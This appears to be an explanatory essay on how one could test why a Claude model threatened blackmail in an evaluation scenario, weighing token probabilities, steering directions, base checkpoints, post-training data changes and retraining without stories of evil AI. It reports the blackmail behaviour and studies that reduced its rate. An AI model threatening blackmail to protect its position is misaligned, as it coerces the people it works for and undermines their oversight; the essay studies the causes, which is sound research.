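Outputs are more informative when a product lets users switch part of the training's effect on and off. For example, an outsider could have counted mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers with and without the Nerdy personality. A large difference would have suggested that something connected with that setting was responsible. But the wording of the personality's prompt alone might have brought up goblins, since people often associate nerds with fantasy.

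If the provider also reported token probabilities, the outsider could measure how likely a model was to threaten blackmail even when it almost never did so. This would make prompt experiments more sensitive, but it wouldn't show how the tendency arose.

An outsider with the final weights could search for directions that make blackmail more or less likely, as Anthropic did with "desperate" in Sonnet 4.5. Finding one would explain part of how the finished model arrives at blackmail, but the outsider still wouldn't know whether the direction came from pretraining or post-training.

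An outsider with the base checkpoint could give it the same scenario as a transcript to continue and measure how often it writes blackmail. A high rate would show that the tendency existed before post-training. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because a base model may fail to follow the scenario or use the email tool properly. The outsider could also test whether the direction found in the finished model has the same effect in the base model.

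Checkpoints saved during post-training would show when the misalignment rate changed. In a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training on a Haiku-class model, the rate fell only slightly and levelled off early. That suggests the tendency was there at the start and that this training did little to remove it. But the starting model had already had supervised fine-tuning on chats, code and mathematics, so the experiment can't separate the effects of that stage from those of pretraining.

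Someone who could change the post-training data could measure its effect directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations, and misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When they prompted for answers that discussed the ethics of the situation and trained on those, the rate fell to about 3%. The first result alone might have looked like evidence that post-training can't fix a problem rooted in pretraining. So whether a post-training remedy succeeds or fails is not a good guide to what caused the problem.

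Testing the claim about stories of evil AI would require changing the pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues came closest with four versions of a Haiku-class model. They trained three on documents about Claude's constitution, gave all four some chat training, and then put them through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned before reinforcement learning remained better aligned than the others. One of the three had the same chat training as the version without the documents, so comparing those two isolates the documents' effect.

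This shows that text in the style of pretraining documents can have a lasting effect on behaviour. It doesn't show that stories of evil AI caused the original problem, because the researchers added new text and left the old stories in the corpus. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* went further and reported that Anthropic had "traced the issue back to training data scraped from the internet".

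To test the claim, Anthropic would have to pretrain the model again without stories of evil AI and then repeat the original post-training. It would need a second model with a similar amount of other fiction removed instead, and ideally a third without stories of humans blackmailing each other. If blackmail fell only in the first model, Anthropic's explanation would have strong support. If it fell most in the third, the LessWrong critic's guess about human blackmail would be more plausible.
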